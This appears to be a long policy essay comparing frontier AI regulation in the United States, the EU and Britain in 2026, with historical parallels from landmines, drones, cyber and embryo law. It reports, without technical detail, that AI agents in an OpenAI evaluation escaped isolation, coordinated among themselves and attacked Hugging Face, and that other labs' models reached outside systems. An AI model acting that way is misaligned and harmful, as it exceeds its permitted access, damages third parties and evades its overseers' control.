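In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached outside systems.

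The break-in changed what politicians argued about. The June order dealt with what criminals or foreign governments might do with a released model, but the agents had attacked another company during a test. Giving the government access to the model before release might not have prevented the attack. Legislators now had a reason to regulate how companies train and test models internally.

Trump responded with an agreement. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

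- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members who receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

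A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These deadlines make the accord more specific than most declarations, and the public will soon see whether the companies meet the first one. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and nobody can fine them for a bad audit. A voluntary scheme that works moderately well can last for years without becoming law, as with DNA screening.

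### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI kill switch, and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Senators told reporters that none of these proposals was moving (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

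The FRONTIER Act has gone through the most revision. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

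Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger ones. The comparison below draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
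| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the developer must do | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards, and answer for harm its models do to others without being told to |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without approval | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders to halt them |
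| Stricter state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal practice into a formal licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before they sell them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

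Jacobs' case for the bill is the opposite of Trump's case for the accord. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy stressed that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, an argument that appeals to Republicans who dislike federal power.

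The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in June 2027, the main rules would start in December 2028, a month before his successor took office. A new president hostile to the law could not repeal it without Congress, but could appoint a regulator who wrote weak standards.

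Narrower bills may be easier to pass. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to Lieu's office. The same requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047 in 2024, but by 2026 it had sponsors from both parties. Like Britain's 2001 ban on reproductive cloning, the bill addresses a danger that hardly anyone defends, and it could pass before Congress settles the wider argument over AI rules.

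### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. After talks failed in February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as The Hill reported. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage.

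Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

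Both decisions can be legally correct, because the California court considered why the government had acted, while the Washington court considered whether the risk the government described could justify the label. But every AI company can influence its own models, so the Washington court's reasoning would let the Pentagon label any AI supplier that asked for limits on how the Pentagon used its models.

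These judges decided the dispute, unlike the American judges who heard lawsuits from the families of people killed by drones. The designation named Anthropic and cost it business, which gave the company standing, and the courts could assess the government's conduct without judging a military strike. Companies may prove more effective plaintiffs on military AI than the people armed forces use it on.

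Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which officials can rewrite. Senator Schiff has tried to set one by statute, introducing a bill in June to limit the use of AI in lethal strikes, according to the Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. The bill does not appear to have passed, but Anthropic's refusal helped bring the question to Congress. Unlike the German parliament with armed drones, American legislators took up these limits only after the military was using the technology.

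California also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Proving that would help the state show that the company could have foreseen the attack. A ruling against OpenAI would show every developer what care a court expects, without any new statute, though the case could take years.

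### What the companies, their staff and campaigners want

On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. The letter later had more than 1,300 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Whitesides and his colleagues responded with a more modest bill, which would mainly have the government monitor how far AI systems can improve themselves.

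In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

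Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the industry was shaping regulation to serve itself, for example by writing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

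Amodei's November proposals are much stricter than the October draft and would burden Anthropic at least as much as any other company. A wait that applied to every company would still help those that were ahead, including Anthropic. The charge is plausible against the October draft but weaker against the November proposals. Neither shows what Anthropic would lobby for if Congress were about to vote.

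OpenAI has its own blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

Campaigners also disagree about the companies. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it and had dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signers, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They shared this criticism of Anthropic without agreeing on any law.

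Other groups had concentrated on Congress. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, among them Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, mainly demanded binding government safety standards, independent audits of the models, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act comes close to meeting all three demands, though its sponsors may have wanted the same things anyway. So far the armed forces have not publicly campaigned against the frontier AI bills as they did against the landmine ban.

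### The case against regulation

The most serious objection to licensing is the power it would give the president. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if companies need White House clearance to sell a model, the president can extract concessions from them, including over what the model may tell people. The events of 2026 support this. An administration that had quarrelled with Anthropic over its contract terms was able to take the company's best models off the market a few months later. A licensing statute would give every later president that power.

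This argument is stronger against secret and informal control than against a statute. Officials can already stop a release, and companies do not know under what conditions they would do so. A law could set out the grounds for a refusal and let the company appeal, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. However, an appeal takes months, and a model may be out of date by the time the company wins.

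Opponents also warn about China. RANE's analysts argue that limits on release and export threaten to slow American companies and help Chinese rivals win foreign markets. A 30-day wait does little harm if competitors are several months behind, but a licence that takes an unpredictable time could permanently send foreign customers elsewhere. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave those customers a reason to doubt American suppliers even without a licensing law.

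Industry and many Republicans want one rule for the whole country. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent standards would reduce fragmentation and support innovation. State laws on frontier safety still differ little, because New York deliberately copied much of California's law. The differences could grow quickly if the three federal bills left every state free to add its own tests.

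The criticism of OpenAI's blueprint also applies to the bills. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model will deceive its operators or attack another company. A legal standard written too early could reward companies for passing poor tests. Supporters can reply that regulators need access to the models to develop better tests, and that the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay gives them time to start.

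### Polls, money and the midterms

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. A poll that Transformer published in early December 2026 found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

Neither result shows how people would vote. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and the only cost it mentioned was slower development, not higher prices or a Chinese lead. In Kreps' experiments on drone strikes, people's answers changed when a question raised new doubts. Still, the polls suggest that a legislator who votes for safety rules runs little risk with voters.

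Campaign spending is the greater risk. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter, uniform national rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Transformer's reporters expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent in the midterms. The companies are funding opposite sides, so their spending may partly cancel out, but a member of Congress who takes up the issue can expect attack advertisements from one side or the other.

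Democrats won the midterms in November 2026 and will take control of Congress in January. The three frontier bills will lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs can then hold hearings and demand the secret framework for early access. Democratic leaders can also bring a bill to the floor, which Republican leaders did not do. The bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has said that the companies should police themselves, and if they meet the deadlines in the accord, he can argue that they are doing so.

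## Frontier AI rules in the European Union and Britain

The European Union has a statute on frontier AI, while the US Congress has yet to pass one. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine the developers of the largest models. Britain has no such law, although the Labour Party promised one before it won the 2024 election. A British government institute tests the newest models with the companies' permission.

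### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" purposes such as sorting job applicants, and hardly covered models that can do many different tasks. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the European Parliament decided that developers of general-purpose models needed duties of their own, because a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot easily test or repair it. Parliament adopted this position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28.

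The law also needed the approval of the Council, where the member governments vote. In November 2023, a few weeks before the talks were due to finish, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, both argued that rules on models would burden European newcomers most. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Italy had no company of the same prominence, so commercial interest explains its position less well. Mistral's argument that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence looked weaker in February 2024, when the company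 announced a partnership with Microsoft, which took a small stake in it.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to be able to block the law in the Council. A law like this passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it. The three countries have about 47 percent of the population, but at least four governments must vote against a law to block it. Parliament could also refuse a deal, but it faced elections in June 2024, and failure in December would probably have delayed the whole Act. Both sides therefore had reason to settle, and they did on 8 December.

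Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model has some light duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that number. At the time, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold, and Mistral's were below it. The compromise gave Parliament binding duties and gave France and Germany a threshold that their own companies' models had not yet reached.

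A model above the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. By 2025, more than thirty models had exceeded the threshold. The first version of the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress set its threshold ten times higher.

### What the largest developers must do

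All developers of general-purpose models must document how they made the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- tell the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the threshold;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
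- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

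The Act describes the duties only in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the law. The code's safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will not accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

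OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so the main effect of its refusal is that the Commission has to assess the company's compliance without an agreed standard.

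### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the Act before they had taken effect. That July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, had called for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late.

The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a version of the changes to the EU's AI Act in May 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It also extended some relief for small firms to medium-sized ones and banned tools that make fake nude images of real people.

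The package did not change the duties on the largest models or their dates. Those duties were already in force and most of the leading companies had signed the code, so a delay would have brought them little. The duties also fall mainly on American firms, so most European companies had no reason to lobby over them. Even so, the episode is a warning that passing a law may not lock in a policy. The three institutions that passed the AI Act after three years of work took only about six months to agree to postpone much of it.

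### Why the Act leaves out military AI

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission had excluded military systems from the start, because the EU treaties leave defence largely to the member states. The governments widened the exclusion to national security, with France pushing hardest. Parliament would have accepted a narrower exemption. Civil liberties groups objected that a government could avoid the rules on police surveillance by calling it national security.

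The legal argument for exempting military AI from the EU's AI Act is sound, since the treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. But the exemption also suited governments that did not want the EU supervising their weapons. If the Act had covered military AI, one reluctant government with a few allies could have delayed the civilian rules too. A model that companies sell to both armies and civilians still has to meet the civilian rules.

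### Britain from Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and set up the AI Safety Institute at the same time. At the summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak was in no hurry to legislate and preferred to rely on existing regulators. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new Labour government's legislative programme that July repeated the aim but did not name a bill.

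Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, first planned a short AI bill that would have made the companies' voluntary promises binding and the institute independent of ministers. Then Donald Trump won the American election. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris declaration. British officials said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The criticism was fair, but ministers had also reportedly just delayed the AI bill to stay in step with Washington.

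Three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. Its scientists had mostly been working on those security risks already, so the new name changed the government's message more than the institute's work.

Copyright made the AI bill harder to pass. The government wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers protested, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords, led on this issue by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to block the plan. Ministers got the data bill through in June. By then Kyle was talking about a single comprehensive AI bill that would cover both copyright and safety and would come no earlier than the next session.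 Combining the two gave anyone unhappy about copyright a reason to fight the safety law, whereas in 2001 ministers had banned reproductive cloning within days by keeping the bill narrow.

The United States had other means of pressure. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain. That December Washington paused the accompanying technology agreement over unrelated trade complaints, including a British tax on digital services. British ministers could see that the AI bill was a risk even if neither government mentioned it. The companies had little to lobby against, because ministers never published a draft bill.

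### The cyber bill of 2026

The question came back in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and Andy Burnham had become prime minister. Legislators attached their proposals to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as hospitals and water. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" with the support of the campaign group ControlAI, Computer Weekly reported. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Peers asked for similar powers in September (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). Ministers were then exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

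A British power to switch off AI models would work only on machines in Britain. Most frontier models run in American data centres, so Britain could cut off its own users' access to a model but could not shut the model down.

Ministers gave different answers within a few weeks. At Labour's autumn conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Copyright law also does little about models trained elsewhere.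 When Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI, it dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers much broader powers. If a power company used an AI model, she wrote, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect it anywhere in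 the world, order tests and impose sanctions.

Both readings are possible, because the regulations that will define the power do not exist yet. Smith's complaint about procedure is stronger, because ministers introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

### The position in December 2026

The cyber bill was close to becoming law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

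Britain still had no bill on frontier AI itself. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and warned that Britain might lose access to the best models. Days earlier the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such tests to become the norm. Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

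The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, where seven of the eleven members are from Reynolds' own Labour Party, had recommended the opposite in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal power to access a model, require incident reports or halt a release. It also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain wherever it was made.

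### A law without many testers, and testers without a law

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The AI Act, a statute | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Who tests the models | Mainly the developers and evaluators they choose | The developers, and AISI when they let it |
| Can officials demand access? | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| Can they stop a model? | Yes, once it is on the market | No specific power |
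| Who can change the arrangement? | Parliament and most governments, on a proposal from the Commission | Ministers or the companies |

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The AI Office in Brussels has struggled to recruit specialists, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help with testing. The Office can demand a model from a developer but may not find much that the developer missed. AISI is able to find such problems but has to persuade developers to act on them. In early December it reported that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, had beaten its hardest hacking test. OpenAI had already released the newer model, and AISI had no power over the release.

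British access also depends on the American government, not just the companies' goodwill. Narayan said his officials had been working with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" for AISI. Under Trump's June order, the American government helps to choose which partners see a new model early, so it could probably end AISI's access even if the companies wanted to continue it. Britain's embryo regulator never had this problem, because the laboratories it licenses are in Britain.

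This is the best argument for Reynolds' caution, and it concerns early access for government testers. His wider warning, that a law would deprive the country of the models themselves, has less support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Britain missed some releases without a frontier law, so the AI Act can account for at most the four-point difference, and European privacy and competition law probably explain some of that. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act for most or all of the period studied, and one withheld model could matter more than a dozen delayed ones.

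Critics who find the EU's approach too weak point out that companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk. The Act also largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, although the OpenAI agents' break-in began during internal use. The British committee found the same gap in Britain. Critics who find the Act too strict, including Meta and the Trump administration, say it burdens developers to guard against dangers that nobody can measure well. That objection is harder to make against AISI, because its job is to measure those dangers.

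The two models could be combined. Britain could require developers to give AISI the access that most of them already give, and the EU could pay for more testers. The British requirement would add little burden for the companies, but the US government might treat it as foreign regulation of American firms, and British ministers have so far not wanted to take that risk.

Instead they are looking abroad. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to start work on a global code for AI in 2027, and Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on a binding convention. If Reynolds is right that no country can regulate these companies alone, a convention is the obvious remedy, but it would need the United States to take part, and US officials reject global governance of AI.

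## What the cases share, and which lessons apply to frontier AI

The table lists the main measures from each case. A "tighter" measure limited what the government, its armed forces, or the country's scientists and companies could do, and a "looser" one gave them more freedom. For measures that nobody has reversed, the last column gives their age in December 2026.

| Measure | Who pushed | Power used | Direction | Reversed? |
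|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on mine exports, 1992 | Senator Leahy | Statute with an expiry date | Tighter | Probably lapsed in 2014, after 22 years |
| US moratorium on mine use, 1996 | Leahy and allies in Congress | Statute | Tighter | Yes, within three years, before it took effect |
| US landmine policies, 2004, 2014, 2020 and 2022 | Presidents, the Pentagon, campaigners | Executive rules | Back and forth | Yes, after about 10, 6, 2 and 3 years |
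| Finland joins the mine ban, 2011 | Ministers, against military advice | Treaty, with parliament's consent | Tighter | Yes, after 14 years |
| Finland leaves the mine ban, 2025 | Defence minister and armed forces | Withdrawal, with parliament's consent | Looser | No, 1 year |
| US drone strike rules, 2013, 2017 and 2022 | Presidents and their officials | Executive rules | Tighter, looser, tighter | Yes, after about 4, 3 and 2 years |
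| US order to publish strike counts, 2016 | Obama | Executive rule | Tighter | Yes, within three years |
| Lawsuits over US drone killings | Victims' families | Courts | No change | Not applicable |
| Lawsuits for US drone documents | ACLU, *New York Times* | Courts | More disclosure | No |
| Lawsuit over Ramstein | Yemeni family | Courts | No lasting change | A higher court overturned the one favourable order after 20 months |
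| German drone missiles, 2022 | Armed forces, several parties | Committee vote | Looser, with conditions | No, 4 years |
| German loitering munitions, 2026 | Defence ministry | Committee vote | Looser, with a spending limit | No, under a year |
| US cyber directive, 2012 | Obama | Executive rule | Tighter | Yes, within six years |
| US cyber act and directive, 2018 | Congress, Pentagon, Trump | Statute and executive rule | Looser | No, 8 years |
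| Japanese cyber laws, 2025 | Cabinet | Statutes | Looser, with safeguards | No, 1 year |
| US refusal of biological inspections, 2001 | Drug companies, security agencies | Executive decision | Blocked a tighter rule | No, 25 years |
| US pause in pathogen funding, 2014 | Scientists, White House | Executive rule | Tighter | Yes, after 3 years |
| US pathogen policy, 2024 | Advisory board, White House | Executive rule | Tighter | Yes, after a year, before it took effect |
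| US ban on pathogen funding, 2026 | Trump | Executive rule | Tighter | No, under a year |
| British embryo research Act, 1990 | Warnock committee, scientists | Statute | Allowed research under licence | No, 36 years |
| British reproductive cloning ban, 2001 | Ministers, after losing in court | Statute | Tighter | No, 25 years |
| British mitochondrial donation, 2015 | Scientists, the regulator | Regulations, with Parliament's consent | Looser | No, 11 years |
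| US rider on embryo editing, 2015 | Representative Aderholt | Yearly funding law | Tighter | No, 11 years |
| US frontier AI order, 2023 | Biden | Executive rule | Tighter | Yes, within 15 months |
| EU AI Act, agreed 2023 | European Parliament | Statute | Tighter | Partly: high-risk rules postponed within three years |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | State legislators | Statute | Tighter | No, 1 year |
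| US early access to AI models, 2026 | Security officials, Trump | Executive order | Tighter | No, 6 months |
| British testing of AI models, 2023 | Sunak | Voluntary agreements | Tighter, without legal force | No, 3 years |

### How long rules last

In theory, statutes should outlast executive rules, and in these cases they mostly have. Twelve of the American executive rules in the table ended under a president of the other party, and the median one lasted a little over three years. Britain's embryo Act has lasted 36 years, and the American rider on embryo editing, which Congress must renew annually, has lasted 11.

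There are exceptions in both directions. Barack Obama's administration upheld George W. Bush's refusal of biological inspections, and Joe Biden's largely kept Donald Trump's cyber directive. Both parties were content with these policies, so no president had much reason to cancel them. The moratorium on mine use, however, never took effect, and the EU postponed much of the AI Act before it applied. Legal form therefore matters most when the parties disagree. It also matters whether renewal is routine, as it is for the rider but apparently was not for the ban on mine exports.

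### Judges and generals

Judges have forced governments to release information more often than they have changed what governments do. In the American drone cases, every family that sued over a killing lost, but the ACLU and the *New York Times* obtained a legal memo and three sets of presidential rules. In the Ramstein case, the family won an order against the German government but lost it on appeal.

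The claim that courts mostly force disclosure is well supported for the use of force abroad but not for domestic regulation. Two cases about conduct at home do not fit it. An English judge's ruling that the law did not cover cloned embryos prompted Parliament to pass a new law within three weeks. In 2026 a California court found one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unconstitutional. Neither case required judges to assess a military strike.

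Generals have something like a veto only when the politicians who hold the votes defer to them. In Washington in 1997, the Joint Chiefs' open opposition to the landmine ban came close to a veto. But Finnish MPs joined the ban in 2011 against military advice, and Germany's Social Democrats kept missiles off drones for years although soldiers had asked for them.

*Do soldiers get a say*, a study using surveys and an experiment in France, Israel, Britain and the United States, helps explain why politicians often give soldiers a say. In all four countries, public support for a military operation depended significantly on whether people believed the soldiers themselves favoured it. People thought willing soldiers fight better, and they cared whether soldiers had consented to the danger. A politician who overrules the military may therefore lose public support. However, the study was about operations,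 and voters may care less what soldiers think of a weapons treaty.

### Campaigners, new threats and legislatures

Campaigners should do best when people can see the harm and foreign governments support them. The landmine campaign had both advantages and won a treaty within six years, but the United States never signed it. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a report from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, finds that most weapons bans came only after governments had seen the harm the weapons did in war. The main exception is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before anyone had used the weapon in battle.

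Visible harm and foreign allies are neither sufficient nor necessary for a campaign to succeed at home. Opponents of drone strikes could point to dead civilians, and many allied governments shared their legal objections, yet the strikes continued. In 2014 American scientists got a pause in funding for risky flu research after a series of laboratory accidents, without pressure from any foreign government. Campaigners with foreign allies can write a treaty without their own government, but that government can't join unless the veto players at home agree.

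A new threat only sometimes changes a settled position quickly. Finland took about three years after Russia invaded Ukraine to leave the landmine ban, and did so after a change of government, while Norway stayed in. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent by mail killed several Americans, but that December the United States still proposed ending the talks on biological inspections. The fastest change was on frontier AI, where Trump signed an order two months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Japan took more than two years to turn its 2022 cyber strategy into law. A threat puts a question on the agenda, but the speed of the response depends on whether someone in office wants the change and whether it needs a vote.

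In these cases, legislatures loosened rules about as often as they tightened them. They voted for looser rules eight times: on American mine use in 1998, American cyber operations, Japanese cyber powers, Finland's exit from the mine ban, German drone missiles, German loitering munitions, mitochondrial donation and the EU's high-risk AI rules. They voted for tighter rules seven times, not counting Britain's 1990 Act, which both permitted and restricted embryo research. Several of the votes to loosen came with new safeguards, such as Japan's supervisory commission. The votes to tighten often burdened few people at home. Hardly anyone wanted to export mines or clone a baby, and the EU's duties on the largest AI models fall mainly on American companies.

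### Do states give up only what they can spare?

The main rival explanation for these patterns is that states give up only weapons they do not need, and that domestic argument has little effect on the decision. Much of the evidence on landmines supports it. Bill Clinton gave up "dumb" mines outside Korea, but the armed forces had "smart" mines to use instead. Norway had already destroyed its mines, and Finland went back to them when it felt threatened. Drones also fit this explanation, because they were too useful for any president to give up.

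Campaigners can influence which weapons governments think they need. Project Ploughshares argues that negotiating a humanitarian ban can itself lower the value that governments see in a weapon, and points out that most countries now reject mines they once considered indispensable. The Finnish case partly supports this, because the politicians who took Finland into the mine ban treaty reduced the army's need for mines by paying for replacement weapons.

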